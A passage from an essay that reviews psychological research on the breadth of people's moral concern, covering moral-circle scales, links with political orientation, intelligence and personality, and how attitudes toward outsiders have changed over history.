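Psychologists also ask people directly who deserves their concern. A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests that person thinks worth considering. In 2016 Charlie Crimston and colleagues introduced a scale with 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, criminals, animals and trees. People place each entity in the inner circle (3 points), in the outer circle (2), on the fringes of concern (1) or outside the moral circle (0), so totals can range from 0 to 90.

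People with higher totals on the scale reported more empathy and a stronger sense of belonging to humanity as a whole. They were also more likely to volunteer and to say they would sacrifice their lives for outsiders. The link with volunteering is more useful evidence that the scale measures more than opinions, because people can say they would sacrifice their lives without ever having to do it.

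In a 2019 study, Adam Waytz and colleagues showed Americans a series of nested circles, ranging from immediate family to everything in existence, and asked how far their concern extended. Liberals tended to choose wider circles than conservatives. When people had to divide a fixed amount of concern among the circles, liberals also gave a larger share to nonhuman beings. If people have a limited amount of concern, extending it further may leave less for those closest to them.

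The size of a person's moral circle is only a rough guide to whom they would help. In 2023 Bastian Jaeger and Matti Wilks analysed judgements by 836 people in four countries. Some of the variation arose because certain people were more generous overall, and some because almost everyone ranked certain beings above others. About as much came from differences in which beings each person favoured. One person might include pigs but exclude criminals, while another did the reverse, and both could have the same total score.

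### Does intelligence or personality widen the circle?

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether people who score higher on intelligence tests have wider moral circles. In the Global Preference Survey, people who rated their maths ability higher also reported more altruism, but the survey did not measure how far that altruism extended. Romano and colleagues found less national favouritism among people with more education, but the relationship was very weak, and education changes what people know and whom they meet as well as how they reason.

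Research on prejudice gives a reason to doubt that intelligence simply widens concern. Many studies have found more prejudice among people with lower cognitive ability, but most of them asked about a narrow range of groups. In 2016 Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford studied attitudes toward a wider range of groups in a large American survey. People with lower scores on a short vocabulary test were more negative about groups that people have little choice about belonging to, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher scores were more negative about groups that people seem to choose, such as Christian fundamentalists. Ability predicted which groups people disliked better than it predicted whether they disliked any. People may still help groups they dislike, but these results do not suggest that intelligence makes people equally well disposed to everyone.

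Reasoning may still reduce favouritism in the moment. Rusch and colleagues describe an experiment by Carsten De Dreu and others in which people favoured their own group more when a second task occupied their minds. This suggests that favouritism comes easily and that resisting it takes some mental effort.

Personality is also related to favouritism, but only moderately. Among 171 German students, Böhm and colleagues found that those who scored higher on honesty and humility were less parochial (a correlation of 0.30 with equal treatment), while those who approved of some groups dominating others were more parochial. These links are only slightly stronger than the one between intelligence and patience, and they come from a single small study.

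### How concern has changed over time

Some of the largest changes in human concern have happened within a few generations. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and voted to abolish slavery in most of its empire in 1833. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Genetic change cannot explain shifts this fast, because even the quickest transitions in Choi and Bowles's model took up to 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

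Behaviour has probably changed less than stated attitudes. Mingliang Yuan and colleagues combined American experiments from 1956 to 2017 and reported in 2022 that cooperation between strangers had risen only slightly. Most participants were students playing for small amounts, so cooperation may have changed more among other people or at higher stakes.

Average scores on intelligence tests also rose by about three points a decade through much of the twentieth century. The psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that better abstract reasoning helped people see things from other people's point of view. The timing fits, but wealth, literacy, travel and legal rights increased over the same period, and any of them could have widened concern without making people more intelligent. British campaigners also won the vote against slavery long before anyone recorded a rise in test scores.

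Concern can also narrow quickly. Germany had one of the best-educated populations in the world in 1935, when its government stripped Jews of their citizenship. Within a decade, that government had organised the murder of about six million Jews across Europe.
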